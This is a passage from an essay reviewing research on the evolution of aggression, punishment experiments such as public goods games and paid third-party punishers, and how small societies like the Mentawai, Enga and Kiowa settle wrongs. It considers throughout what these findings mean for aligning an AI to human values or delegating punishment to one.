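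McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, objects that nobody can date the origin of language well enough to test the idea, and that faces kept getting more lightly built long after people could certainly talk. He instead seeks an explanation in how fiercely men had to compete for mates, which among modern hunter-gatherers depends mainly on population density. McCall also reviews critics who doubt that domestication produces a consistent set of traits. If they are right, we could infer little about temper from short faces.

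Evidence from recent societies is mixed. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (Garfield, Ringen and colleagues, 2023) searched ethnographic documents on 131 mostly non-industrial societies and found evidence of execution in 34 percent. Execution was moderately associated with social stratification, which fits poorly with a theory about egalitarian foragers. But the study coded punishments for adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and breaches of religious and food rules, not for bullying, so it is a poor test of Boehm's claim. I expect any theory about behaviour 300,000 years ago to stay uncertain, and this one seems plausible but far from established.

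### War and self-sacrifice

The economist Samuel Bowles has argued that fighting between groups helped kindness evolve within them. He and Jung-Kyoo Choi modelled "parochial altruism", which is self-sacrifice for one's own group combined with hostility to outsiders. In their simulations, neither tendency was likely to spread alone, but the two could spread together because groups with many altruistic fighters won wars. Bowles later argued from archaeological and ethnographic records that ancestral warfare was deadly enough for altruism to have spread this way.

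In an invented example, two bands have 100 people each, with 80 altruists in the first and 20 in the second. Altruists die in battle more often than shirkers, so their share falls by four percentage points in each band. But the first band wins the war and grows to 150, while the second shrinks to 50. The first now has 114 altruists and the second has 8. Altruists have grown from 100 to 122 of the 200 people overall, even though their share fell within each band.

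This depends on the bands continuing to differ in their share of altruists. If people keep moving between them, the shares become much the same, and altruists still lose out to shirkers within each band. Wrangham thinks human groups mixed too much and died out too rarely for the process to have mattered. He adds that chimpanzees die in fights between groups at roughly the rate mobile hunter-gatherers do, and their groups differ genetically about as much, yet they haven't become gentle within their own groups. Human societies with more war also tend to have more violence between individuals, the opposite of what we would expect if war made groups more peaceful internally.

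Even if Bowles is right, the benefit went to the winning band. Some of its altruists died in the fighting, and the losing band lost half its people.

### Do violent men have more children?

If aggression spread because it benefited aggressive men, we might expect those men to have more children in societies with a lot of feuding. In 1988 the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon reported that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had taken part in a killing had more wives and more children than men who had not.

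Critics, among them the anthropologist Brian Ferguson, replied that killers might have more children for other reasons, such as being older or being headmen. Age alone can produce a large difference. Suppose men of 30 have two children, men of 50 have six, and killing has no effect. If 10 of 100 younger men and 50 of 100 older men have killed someone, the killers will average 5.3 children and the others 3.4. Chagnon did compare men within age groups, which reduces this problem, but some of it can remain if the groups are broad. A survey of living men also leaves out violent men whose enemies killed them young, so it can make violence look safer than it was.

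Stephen Beckerman and colleagues avoided some of these problems in 2009 by reconstructing the life histories of warriors among the Waorani of Ecuador, who had an extremely high homicide rate. The more aggressive warriors did not have more wives or children, and fewer of their children survived to adulthood. Beckerman's group suggested that the timing of revenge might explain the contrast with the Yanomamö. Yanomamö feuds paused more often, which gave men time to raise families.

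The two results needn't conflict, since the payoff from aggression in the hawk-dove game also depends on what others do. Neither shows what happened over the hundreds of thousands of years in which human temperament evolved. Where violence does lead to more children, it may also harm someone else. Garfield and colleagues cite research among the Tsimane of Bolivia that linked men's violence against their partners to higher fertility. If the violence caused the higher fertility, it increased the men's reproductive success while harming the women.

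### How violent were foragers?

Estimates of how many foragers died violently matter to all these theories, and researchers have disputed the estimates for decades. Lawrence Keeley's *War Before Civilization* (1996) and Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) gathered figures from excavations and ethnographies and concluded that people without states were far more likely to die by violence than people in modern states. Ferguson objected that Pinker's list exaggerated prehistoric war by relying on unusually violent sites. Douglas Fry argued that much of the killing among mobile foragers came from personal quarrels and should not count as war.

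In small populations, a single death can change the figures greatly. Imagine a band of 50 people in which 30 people die over 20 years, one of them killed by another person. Violence accounts for 3 percent of deaths, which sounds modest, but the annual rate is 100 killings per 100,000 people, far above that of almost any modern country. One more killing would double both figures, and an observer who stayed for only two years would probably have recorded none.

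Recent work has not produced an agreed rate. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, from December 2025, attributes the dispute partly to different definitions of war, colonial governments suppressing fighting before anthropologists arrived, and doubt about whether the surviving archaeological sites are typical. It concludes that mobile foragers do wage war, but its scale, frequency and severity vary. Majolo and colleagues warn against combining different kinds of killing, as a 2016 comparison of species did with infanticide, cannibalism and the killing of adults.

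How violent people are seems to depend a good deal on their conditions. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions*, published in November 2025, used records of skull and face injuries in 7,983 adults from 116 sites or clusters of sites in the Central Andes, covering 10,000 years. It linked peace to a stable climate and little pressure on resources. The records extend well beyond foragers, and they count injuries, many of which may not have been fatal. But if violence rises and falls with climate and population pressure, an AI could reduce it by improving harvests, without changing anyone's temperament.

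### From "it evolved" to "it is worth keeping"

Even if anger, revenge and raiding all evolved because they benefited somebody, it wouldn't follow that we should keep them. The hawk-dove model shows that a trait can persist while making everyone worse off, and the Tsimane research suggests that a trait can persist when it benefits the aggressor and harms the victim. An evolved function is at most a reason to check what a trait does now before removing it, as some philosophers also recommend for biological enhancement.

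An evolutionary origin might even count against a value. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers say the same of our values, because natural selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors leave more descendants, whether or not those attitudes were correct.

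Ruth is convinced that Tom deserves to suffer. If people have such convictions because angry people got better treatment, she would feel sure of it whether or not it was true. Dale and Saad cite the philosopher Isaac Wiegman's attempt to debunk retribution in this way. The argument doesn't affect the practical case for punishment, since a fine can deter Tom whatever he deserves. But it is hard to limit the argument to retribution. Sympathy for Tom presumably evolved too, and an argument that discredited every evolved value would leave an AI with nothing to aim for. Dale and Saad acknowledge that such arguments are extremely controversial, but they think AI designers must deal with them because a capable AI might find them convincing and change its values.

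*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes nearly the opposite view. It proposes a scientific definition of "human values" for AI systems to study: the set of preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have. The essay rejects coherent extrapolated volition as too vague for this purpose. The evolved preferences include things people want for themselves, such as all the money in the bank, and the compromises that let them live together, such as not being allowed to take it. The essay doesn't claim that evolutionary psychology has already identified all these preferences, and proposes that AI systems help identify them.

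The definition ranks some outcomes but not all. By almost everyone's moral intuitions, a living humanity is better than an extinct one, but those intuitions may not settle whether Ruth should be compensated or should forgive Tom and forget it. Where evolved wishes do harm in modern conditions, as a taste for sugar does, the author would fall back on something like Yudkowsky's proposal and ask what people would want if they knew more.

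A critic in the comments objects that copying human values into an AI would not make it good, or even safe, because those values conflict with one another and include ambition, hierarchy and dominance. The critic also expects values drawn from evolution to favour one's own tribe, and regards concern for all humanity as a late and unusual development. The author replies that the definition covers only the values that the great majority share, and adds that in a world with nuclear weapons people would be wise to count the whole species as their tribe.

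That last reply is sensible, but it comes from thinking about nuclear weapons and has little to do with our ancestors' preferences. Another commenter suggests that the proposal continues Yudkowsky's, since the difficult cases still depend on reflection. Limiting the definition to shared values doesn't exclude hostile ones either. The wish to see a cheat suffer may be among the most widely shared human feelings, so an AI following the essay might have to count Ruth's wish as a human value. An AI persuaded by the debunking argument would discount her wish because it evolved.

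## Does punishment keep people cooperating in experiments?

In the hawk-dove game, hawks die out once the rest of the group punishes fighting severely enough, but those who do the punishing may lose by it. For more than 25 years, economists have used a simple game to test whether people will pay to punish a cheat, and whether their group is better off when they do.

### The public goods game

Ruth, Tom, Ada and Peter each have 20 units of money, and each privately decides how much to put toward a shared drain. Every unit contributed pays 0.4 to each of them, including anyone who gave nothing:

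earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × everyone's contributions

If all four give 20, the drain gets 80 and each of them ends up with 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. But Tom gets back only 0.4 of each unit he contributes, so he earns more by keeping it whatever the others do. If the other three give everything and he gives nothing, he ends up with 44 and each of them with 24. That is 12 more for him than if all four had given 20, and 24 less for the other three combined.

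In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) added a second stage in which players see what the others gave and can buy punishment points against them. Each point takes away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. The first two points cost 1 unit each, and further points cost more. If Ruth, Ada and Peter buy one point each, Tom drops from 44 to 30.8, less than he would have earned by contributing. If Ruth leaves the punishing to the other two, he keeps 35.2, which is still more than he would have earned by contributing. If everyone were selfish, each player would leave the punishing to someone else, and the new stage would change nothing.

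It changed a great deal. The players were 112 students at the University of Zurich, who played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some played in groups that stayed together, while others joined a new group every round. Their average contributions, out of 20, were:

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
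| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players mainly punished people who gave less than the rest of the group, with bigger fines for bigger shortfalls. In the groups that stayed together, players who had held something back gave more in the round after a fine 89 percent of the time.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In their review *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) point out that many people give more when they see others giving more, so a punished player might have raised his contribution anyway. In two-player studies that controlled for this, the fine had no additional effect. But contributions in Zurich jumped in the first round in which players could punish, before anyone had done so. The threat of punishment therefore evidently raises contributions, but it is less certain that being fined makes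 a player give more.

Higher contributions do not guarantee higher earnings, because a fine destroys the target's money and costs the punisher money too. At first, both groups that stayed together and groups of strangers earned less with punishment than without it. The groups that stayed together earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20 percent more by the tenth. Groups of strangers earned more with it only in the last two rounds, by about 10 percent at the end.

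*Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, which Fehr and Gächter published two years later, argues that people pay to punish strangers because they feel negative emotions toward those who don't contribute. Such emotions might make Ruth want to change Tom's behaviour, or just to make him suffer. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) separated these two motives in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* by sometimes letting people punish in secret. Their 111 participants, all men, entrusted money to strangers who could return half of it, a quarter of it or nothing. A participant could then pay to reduce a stranger's earnings, and in half the games the stranger would never find out.

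Participants paid to punish strangers who returned nothing even when the stranger would not find out, though they did so more often and spent more when the stranger would. Afterwards they rated deterrence as a much stronger motive than retribution. But their ratings of retribution had no clear relation to how much they had punished in secret. An AI might therefore learn very little by asking Ada whether she was motivated by a sense of justice or a wish for revenge.

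### Punishment by people who lost nothing

Everyone who punishes Tom over the drain has lost money because of him. Ada lost nothing when he missed Ruth's harvest, but if people in her position were willing to pay to punish him, punishment could reach much further. In 2004 Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people would do this, using groups of three. Player A has 100 points and can give up to 50 to B, who has none. C has 50 points and can spend them on punishing A, who loses 3 points for each one C spends.

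Whenever A gave less than half, about 60 percent of the Cs punished. When A gave nothing, C spent 14 points on average, which reduced A's total by 42 but still left A with 58, more than the 50 from an equal split. Fehr and Fischbacher also compared outsiders with victims. For every 10 points that A held back, victims took away nearly 14 and outsiders about 6, so A lost money by holding points back when the victim could punish, but gained money when only an outsider could.

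Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, note that this may be because the experiment had only one outsider. Two outsiders who each spent 14 points would together take 84 of A's 100, provided neither left the punishment to the other.

Outsiders also considered how a cheater's partner had behaved. In another of Fehr and Fischbacher's games, two players could each cooperate or cheat while a third looked on. Of the onlookers, 46 percent paid to punish a player who cheated a cooperative partner, but only 21 percent paid to punish players who had cheated each other.

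In *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation* (2018), Hou, Wang and colleagues ran a public goods experiment with 280 students and found that contributions rose most when outsiders could both punish and reward participants.

### Fining the people who contribute

Most of the early experiments took place in Western Europe and the United States. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each unit spent on punishment took 3 from the target. These are the average contributions in six of the cities:

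| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Across all 16 cities, punishment raised contributions in 11 and made no statistically clear difference in the other five.

Students in every city punished people who gave less than they did, and the differences between cities were modest. Cities varied much more in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as punishing someone who gave at least as much as the punisher. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Some of it may have been well meant, since a player who gives 5 and punishes another who gives 5 may want the group to give more. But revenge probably explains a good deal of it. After being punished, players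 tended to do more antisocial punishing in the next round, and although they did not know who had punished them, they could guess that it was the generous players.

Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare-dodging. A comparison of 16 groups of students cannot establish causation, but it suggests that private punishment works worst where courts are weak, which is where people would seem to need it most.

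The rules of these games also kept players from seeing who had fined them, whereas in ordinary life Tom would know which of his neighbours had stopped speaking to him. Experiments on counter-punishment, including one that Nikos Nikiforakis published in 2008, let players answer a fine with another fine. Raihani and Bshary conclude from the wider evidence that punishment often provokes retaliation where theory predicts cooperation. At the prices in the 16-city experiment, if Ruth spends 4 on fining Tom and he spends 4 on fining her back, each of them loses 16. If Tom then started contributing fully, the group would gain 12 a round, so it would take almost three rounds to make up the 32 they lost between them.

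Raihani and Bshary also suspect that people often punish to compete. If Peter resents Tom's bigger house, he can get ahead of Tom by paying 1 to make him lose 3, whatever Tom has done. In one single-round experiment they cite, people who gave nothing to the group punished as much as those who contributed.

### Does the group end up richer?

Gächter and colleagues reported in 2008 that punishment brings net gains if the game lasts long enough. This fits the Zurich results, where losses came early and gains came late, because players who expect punishment give others less reason to punish them.

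In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the details of the game. Earlier experiments had usually changed only one or two features. They varied 14, including group size, the number of rounds, the price of a fine and whether players could talk, and ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people recruited online.

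On average, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had, but it lowered earnings. On a scale where 0 is what groups earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody contributes everything, groups scored 0.71 without punishment and 0.63 with it. For Ruth and her neighbours, that would be a drop from about 28.5 units each to 27.6. A second wave of experiments found a smaller drop, from 0.72 to 0.68, but that result was borderline and could be due to chance.

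But the effect varied widely. In one version in the second wave, punishment cut the score from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised the score from 0.63 to 0.81. Whether players could talk mattered most by far, perhaps because talking let them agree on what everyone owed and whom to fine. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile only if players could talk, so the gains reported in 2008 do not come from length alone. The price and severity of the fines, which experimenters have studied a great deal, made almost no difference.

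### Do people punish strangers outside the laboratory?

In a laboratory game, a player who is annoyed with another player can usually only pay to fine them or put up with it. Ruth can also refuse to lend Tom her tools, share next year's harvest with someone else, or ask him to make up for the lost crop. Raihani and Bshary think that laboratory games may exaggerate people's willingness to punish because they leave out such alternatives. They cite work by Francesco Guala, Eric Pedersen and others suggesting that people often do not punish when they have a real opportunity to do so.

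Loukas Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and colleagues ran field experiments on how people respond to strangers who drop litter. A bystander can rebuke the litterer, but may well prefer to say nothing and withhold help later. Raihani and Bshary cite this work as evidence that people punish by withholding help. This is attractive because a litterer who doesn't get help may never know why, and so is less likely to turn nasty than one who is told off.

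Western students may also be unusually keen punishers. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, a 2006 study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, tested 1,762 adults in 15 populations and found that willingness to punish varied a great deal. In several populations, some people punished offers for being too generous. On Yasawa Island in Fiji, villagers were much less willing to punish than students in Atlanta were in the same games, as Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, report. Most of the villagers accepted an offer of nothing. (Small societies have other ways of dealing with wrongdoers.)

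Punishment could sustain cooperation even when it is rare, because a credible threat seldom has to be carried out. In the Zurich groups that stayed together, most punishment took place in the early rounds. But punishment would also be rare if people cooperated for other reasons, so nobody can tell from the number of punishments alone whether the threat sustains cooperation.

### What happens when punishers earn money by it

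Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that paying outsiders to punish more can reduce cooperation. In their first experiment, 950 Americans recruited online chose whether to keep $20 or split it equally with another person. Some had no punisher. Others knew that a third person could fine them $5 or $10 whether or not they shared, and would get either nothing or a bonus of unstated size for doing so. About 58 percent shared with no punisher, about 59 percent with an unpaid punisher, and about 49 percent with a paid one. The size of the fine made no difference.

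The second experiment, with 668 people, lasted 12 rounds. Sharing declined over four rounds without a punisher, as it usually does in such games. It then held steady when players faced unpaid punishers and dropped when they faced paid ones. So unpaid punishers did not raise sharing in a single round, but they seemed to stop its decline over several rounds.

Paid punishers fined 72 percent of people who kept everything, while unpaid punishers fined 51 percent. They also fined 23 percent of people who had shared, compared with 8 percent. People shared less when the punisher was paid, even though these rates should have made sharing slightly more attractive financially. If the rates applied to a $10 fine, sharing would cost a player $5.10 on average with a paid punisher and $5.70 with an unpaid one. The drop in sharing began in the first round with a paid punisher, before anyone had received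 a fine.

Alam and Rai's explanation is that people respond to what they think the punisher wants. If Ada gives up money to fine Tom, he can infer that she cares about the harvest. If she earns a bonus for each fine, she may fine him even when he behaves well, so he has less reason to cooperate. Payment may also change what people think the game is about. In a later experiment, 72 percent of those who imagined a paid punisher thought the purpose was to earn as much as possible, compared with 53 percent of those who imagined an unpaid one.

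The third experiment tested whether people would learn to trust a paid punisher who was always fair. In it, 994 people played eight rounds against what they believed was a human punisher, though a program decided the fines. The program took $10 from everyone who kept the money and nothing from anyone who shared, so a player finished each round with $10 either way. Sharing rose over time, but people who thought the punisher was paid kept sharing less than the others, and the gap did not appear to narrow.

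Alam and Rai told some of the 1,011 people in their fourth experiment that the punisher could fine only players who kept all the money. Those people shared more, especially when the punisher was paid, and the difference between paid and unpaid punishers largely disappeared. This rule had a larger effect than a punisher's good record. When Alam and Rai pooled the 12,395 decisions from all four experiments, they confirmed that people shared less when the punisher was paid.

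The people whom punishment was meant to protect did not expect this. Alam and Rai let 399 receivers, the players hoping for a share of the $20, choose a punisher and told them to make as much money as possible. Only a third chose to have none, while 42.5 percent, the largest group, chose a paid punisher. Most of that group also chose the larger fine. They could expect $4.73 each, almost 20 percent less than the $5.84 they would have made with no punisher.

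Their mistake was natural. When Alam and Rai described the game to 286 other people, 89 percent correctly expected paid punishers to punish more, but 63 percent wrongly concluded that receivers would earn more as a result. People's view of the player with the $20 also seems to depend on which role they imagine themselves in. Among those who imagined being receivers, 78 percent thought that player cared more about money than about fair treatment, compared with 49 percent of those who imagined holding the $20.

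All the participants were American, and a one-off choice over $20 is very different from policing. But Alam and Rai also found the same basic effect in a public goods game. They suggest that ticket quotas and other rewards for punishing may make people less willing to obey the law, which is plausible but would need testing on actual police forces.

### Delegating punishment to a machine

Suppose the village asks an AI to fine people who cheat. This resembles Stuart Russell's suggestion of replacing revenge with an equally effective policy of deterrence. The experiments offer some hints about whether the fines could work as well as revenge, but applying them to an AI is inference, because the players believed that their punishers were people.

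A machine would have advantages over human punishers. It need not envy Tom's house or take revenge when he fines it back, and it would have no friends to favour, whereas people do favour theirs. In *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment*, Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked students to imagine that a friend or a stranger had divided money unfairly, and the students punished the friend less.

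But accuracy would probably not be enough to make people cooperate. Alam and Rai's program never fined the wrong person, and players who thought it was a paid human still held back. If the company that runs the village AI keeps a share of the fines, Tom may see the machine much as those players saw a paid punisher, however good its record. Even if nobody profits, he may not know that. It would probably help to publicly bar the machine from fining anyone who has kept a bargain, and to let the villagers check that the limit holds, though they might be tempted to leave the checking to one another too.

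Tom might also learn less from a machine's fine than from a neighbour's. When Ada gives up money to punish him, he learns that she disapproves. An automatic deduction might look like a price for staying at home, and if he thinks the price is reasonable, he may pay it every year. The villagers could reduce this risk by setting the rules themselves and having the machine explain each fine in their terms.

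An AI may be more useful for deciding whether to punish at all. Alsobay and colleagues trained a fairly simple statistical model on their first wave of games and used it to predict how groups in the second wave would do with punishment. It predicted more accurately than any of the 553 people who tried the same task. The 53 academics among them did no better as a group than the laypeople. A village is much more complicated than a game with 14 settings, but a system that could make such predictions for real groups might advise Ruth's neighbours to talk through the harvest arrangements first and fine nobody. They might not take the advice. Most of Alam and Rai's receivers wanted a punisher, and if the villagers do too, they could vote for an AI that punishes harshly and leaves them poorer.

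## How do small societies deal with wrongdoers?

A player in a laboratory game can fine a cheat and never see him again, but people in a small society have to go on living near the wrongdoer, often with no police to call. Anthropologists disagree about how often people outside a dispute punish thieves, adulterers and brawlers in these societies. Researchers who follow individual disputes find that neighbours mostly help the two sides to settle, but a large survey of ethnographic writing found punishment by outsiders almost everywhere.

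The disagreement stems from two ideas of justice. Retributive justice makes wrongdoers suffer for what they did, while restorative justice makes up for the victim's loss and brings the offender back into the community. A single payment can serve both purposes, so two researchers can describe it differently.

### Paying for a pig

The Mentawai live on islands off the west coast of Sumatra. In 2017, soon after arriving there for a long stay, the anthropologist Manvir Singh skipped what he thought was an informal meeting with two brothers about building a house next to theirs. The brothers had postponed a hunting trip to wait for him and had to cancel a small ceremony. In *How justice works in a small-scale society*, Singh recalls that they demanded 200,000 rupiah, or about $15.

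Among the Mentawai, a victim can seek a payment from the offender called *tulou*. Part of it replaces the loss and the rest is a penalty. The victim has to start the process by going to the offender or hiring a mediator, often an elder or a shaman. The mediator may carry offers back and forth so that angry people don't have to meet, or bring the two sides together and run the discussion. The offender pays in pigs, trees, gardens or cooking pots, often with help from relatives, and the victim then pays the mediator.

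Singh recorded one of these meetings after a man's deer trap killed a neighbour's cow, the only one in the area. About thirty people came. The cow's owner asked for two cows, a chainsaw, several pigs and some large woks, among other things. The trapper's relatives worked through the list from the cheapest item up, agreed to much of it, and refused the chainsaw. After an hour, one of them called the demands outrageous, old accusations of sorcery came up, and both sides shouted until the onlookers calmed them down. The mediators then suggested dropping the chainsaw and one of the cows. The owner's eldest son agreed because he wanted the families to stay on good terms.

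Singh collected details of 444 wrongs and found no case in which outsiders directly punished the offender, though he had expected the community to step in when an offender refused to pay. When a man would not pay, only the victim's side ever seized his cooking pots. Nearly a fifth of the wrongs led to no payment. But outsiders did mediate. Singh had details of 71 cases handled by local mediators, and in three quarters of them the mediator came from neither side's clan.

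The records may make Mentawai justice look gentler than it is. For the main analysis in *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, Fitouchi and Singh (2023) kept 302 cases. To keep the analysis simple, they left out cases in which the victim had retaliated before the two sides exchanged goods. One of these, which they also excluded because key details were unresolved, began when a villager killed a large pig that had burst into the settlement. The pig's owner killed one of the villager's pigs in return. Singh also had no good way to tell whether neighbours quietly avoided people who refused to pay.

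### An Enga hearing

The Enga, who number about half a million, are gardeners and pig-keepers in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. In *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts*, Wiessner (2020) reports on 333 cases her team observed in three village courts.

Many disputes turn violent before anyone holds a hearing. In 46 percent of the cases, somebody had already answered the wrong with some form of violence. Other people then persuade the two sides to try a "worry court", where each gives local leaders a small gift of equal value to mediate in public. If that fails, they can go to the village court. A panel of five or more magistrates sits in the open air, in front of a crowd of anything from 30 to more than 200 people. (Dogs, pigs and drunks frequently interrupt.)

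Both sides tell their stories, and witnesses and onlookers join in. If a pig has wrecked a garden, the magistrates may go and look at the damage. After one to three hours, they announce a settlement of up to 1,000 kina, or about $330. In property disputes, they try to cover the loss exactly and add no penalty, since a penalty might look like bias. They can jail people for up to six months, but in 333 cases they never recommended it or called the police.

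The court does not check whether the offender pays, so relatives and neighbours take over. Wiessner's team followed up 42 court settlements. The offender's side paid more than the court had ordered in 27 of them and less in 10. In all nine assault cases they paid more, by an average of 93 percent, because a lasting grudge over an injury could lead to more fighting.

Much of this money came from people other than the offender, and 39 percent of the main contributors were distant relatives of the offender or not related at all. In one case a woman wanted to divorce her young husband, who drank, smoked marijuana and neglected his family. A leader in the crowd, who like the husband had lost his father early, put down 160 kina on the spot to compensate her and give him another chance. But in three of the 42 cases nobody helped, because the offender was stingy, uncooperative or a repeat offender.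 By keeping their money, the neighbours in effect punished the offender at no cost to themselves.

In about a third of cases, the settlement left one side dissatisfied. Domestic violence came up in 55 percent of the marriage disputes, yet magistrates and neighbours try hard to keep couples with children together. They allow divorce when a woman's life is in danger, but a settlement that pleases the crowd could still send a woman home to a man who beats her.

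A hearing also establishes what happened, which may matter as much as the payment. ASU News' *Reciprocal cooperation is not just a game* describes a model of this by the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew. Suppose Ruth and Tom each help whoever helped them last time. Tom thinks his bad back excused him from the harvest, but Ruth disagrees and refuses to help him the next year. He takes that as an unprovoked wrong and refuses in turn, and neither ever has a reason to start again. In the model, they ask an arbitrator which of them was at fault, and both act on the answer. Cooperation then recovers without the arbitrator having to punish anybody, even if the arbitrator is often wrong, because Ruth and Tom now agree about who owes what.

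### Why does the victim get the money?

Fitouchi and Singh think that fines in small societies, such as a pig, serve mainly to repair the relationship between offender and victim and to prevent a feud. They call this the relation-restoration hypothesis. In their view, this is why it matters who receives the pig. The recipient would not matter if the fine's only purpose were to deter wrongdoing.

Suppose Tom's absence cost Ruth 10. If he pays her exactly 10, she has her loss back, but she has little reason to think he will turn up next year. She therefore wants a penalty as well, say another 5. If Tom expects her help to be worth 25 to him in future, any payment between 15 and 25 is better for both of them than a permanent break. If she demands 30, he would sooner lose her as a partner, and he may hit back. (The numbers are invented, but they show why a penalty can be too small or too large.)

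The hypothesis predicts that third parties will mediate more than they punish, that people will prefer compensation to simply hurting the offender, and that relatives will need to pay each other less, because they have other reasons to get along. Fitouchi and Singh tested it among the Mentawai and two other peoples.

The Kiowa hunted bison on horseback on the American Great Plains until the 1870s. In 1935 an anthropologist asked older Kiowa about offences from that time, and Fitouchi and Singh analysed 91 of them, nearly half of which were adultery or wife-stealing. Nobody punished the offender in 44 percent of cases. Victims punished the offender in 30 percent, and their relatives did in about 16 percent. Third parties punished in 6.6 percent, or 8.8 percent counting two believable threats. They stepped in to stop a fight or urge peace far more often, in 37 percent. Sometimes they had a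 religious specialist offer a pipe to the angrier side. Anyone who smoked it swore to take no further revenge, and the ceremony did not decide who was right, so neither side lost face.

The Kiowa, however, did not fit the prediction about compensation. Victims received horses or other goods after 25 percent of offences, while 46 percent led to plain harm, such as killing the offender or destroying his property. These accounts were also memories, some decades old, and people probably remember a killing better than a quiet apology.

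Fitouchi and Singh relied on general descriptions from the 1930s to the 1950s for the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan. A killer fled to the home of a ritual specialist called the leopard-skin chief, which the victim's family could not enter. Once tempers cooled, the chief negotiated a payment of forty cattle. The family had to look unwilling, so he sometimes threatened to curse them or even staged a mock battle, which let them accept without seeming weak. Compensation for adultery was normally six cattle, but rarely more than one between close kinsmen. This fits the prediction about relatives, though people may simply dislike making their relatives pay.

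### Sixty societies, a different answer

Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues reach a very different conclusion in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*. They searched a digital library of ethnographies for passages on offences and sanctions in 60 mostly non-industrial societies. The search returned 15,380 passages, and they based their results on the 3,961 that at least two people read and coded.

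An estimated 36.9 percent of these passages contain evidence of third-party punishment, and 2.9 percent contain evidence of punishment by the victim. A society counted as having a kind of punishment if at least two of its passages clearly showed it. By that test, 94 percent of societies had third-party punishment and 67 percent had punishment by the victim.

Some of the societies that Garfield and colleagues describe had no courts. Among the Copper Inuit of the Arctic, people chose an avenger after a murder. Among the Mbuti of the Congo Basin, a whole camp might ridicule or shun an offender. Most of the punishers had their community's backing, so Garfield and colleagues see little support for theories in which individuals enforce rules on their own initiative, as players do in laboratory games.

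### Why the counts disagree

The figures of 94 percent and 6.6 percent can both be right, because the first is a share of societies and the second is a share of offences. If third parties punished 6.6 percent of offences everywhere, and an ethnographer described 70 offences in each society, about 95 percent of the societies would have at least two examples of third-party punishment. The Kiowa, with six examples, would count as a society that has it.

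The broad definition of punishment partly explains why outsiders punish so much more often than victims in the passages. Garfield and colleagues count any harm or loss that someone imposes because of an offence, including ridicule. Wiessner calls third-party punishment rare among the Enga, but crowds ridiculed or swore at people in 11 percent of the hearings she analysed. The definition could also cover a magistrate's order to pay compensation, which Wiessner regards as restoration.

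Another difference is that Garfield and colleagues treat the victim's relatives as third parties, while Singh put close relatives on the victim's side. Moving them to the victim's side would hardly change the result, because only 0.8 percent of the passages involved punishment on behalf of kin.

Institutions probably matter more. The 60 societies include Korean farmers living under a penal code and a Taiwanese trading town with courts and prison sentences. In a preliminary count of 1,176 passages about punishment on behalf of the wider community, about 38 percent described punishment involving institutions, 27 percent described punishment without them, and the rest were unclear or described both. Excluding the institutional passages still leaves hundreds of examples, which are hard to reconcile with the claim that third-party punishment hardly exists outside states.

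The passages include general rules as well as events. "We kill thieves" counts as evidence of punishment even if nobody has killed a thief in living memory. Singh excluded such statements and kept only actual cases. A rule can deter people without anyone enforcing it, so it is worth recording, but it is weak evidence of what usually happens after a theft.

Ethnographers are also more likely to record a public flogging than a neighbour's refusal to lend tools. The search used subject headings such as "execution of justice" and "offenses against the state", which probably favoured official punishment over private bargaining.

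An earlier survey shows how much the amount of text can matter. Garfield and colleagues in 2023 used one ethnography for each of 131 societies and looked for punishments for five kinds of offence. They found at least one in 66 percent of societies, with physical punishment in 38 percent and fines or other material penalties in 35 percent. Longer books were more likely to contain every type of punishment. They found only one explicit statement that a punishment did not occur. The later study drew on about 14 documents per society, so it had many more chances to find an example. (The two studies also looked for different things, so some of the gap between 66 and 94 percent has other causes.)

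The case records are better evidence of who usually deals with a stolen pig, though they cover only a handful of peoples. The survey is better evidence that nearly every society has some offences that outsiders will punish.

### Cowards and deserters

Whether third parties punish a wrongdoer seems to depend heavily on the kind of offence. Among the Kiowa, third parties punished, or credibly threatened to punish, only 1 of 69 private wrongs, such as adultery and theft. They did so for 7 of 22 offences that threatened the whole tribe, such as murder, treason or spoiling a bison hunt, which could leave everyone hungry.

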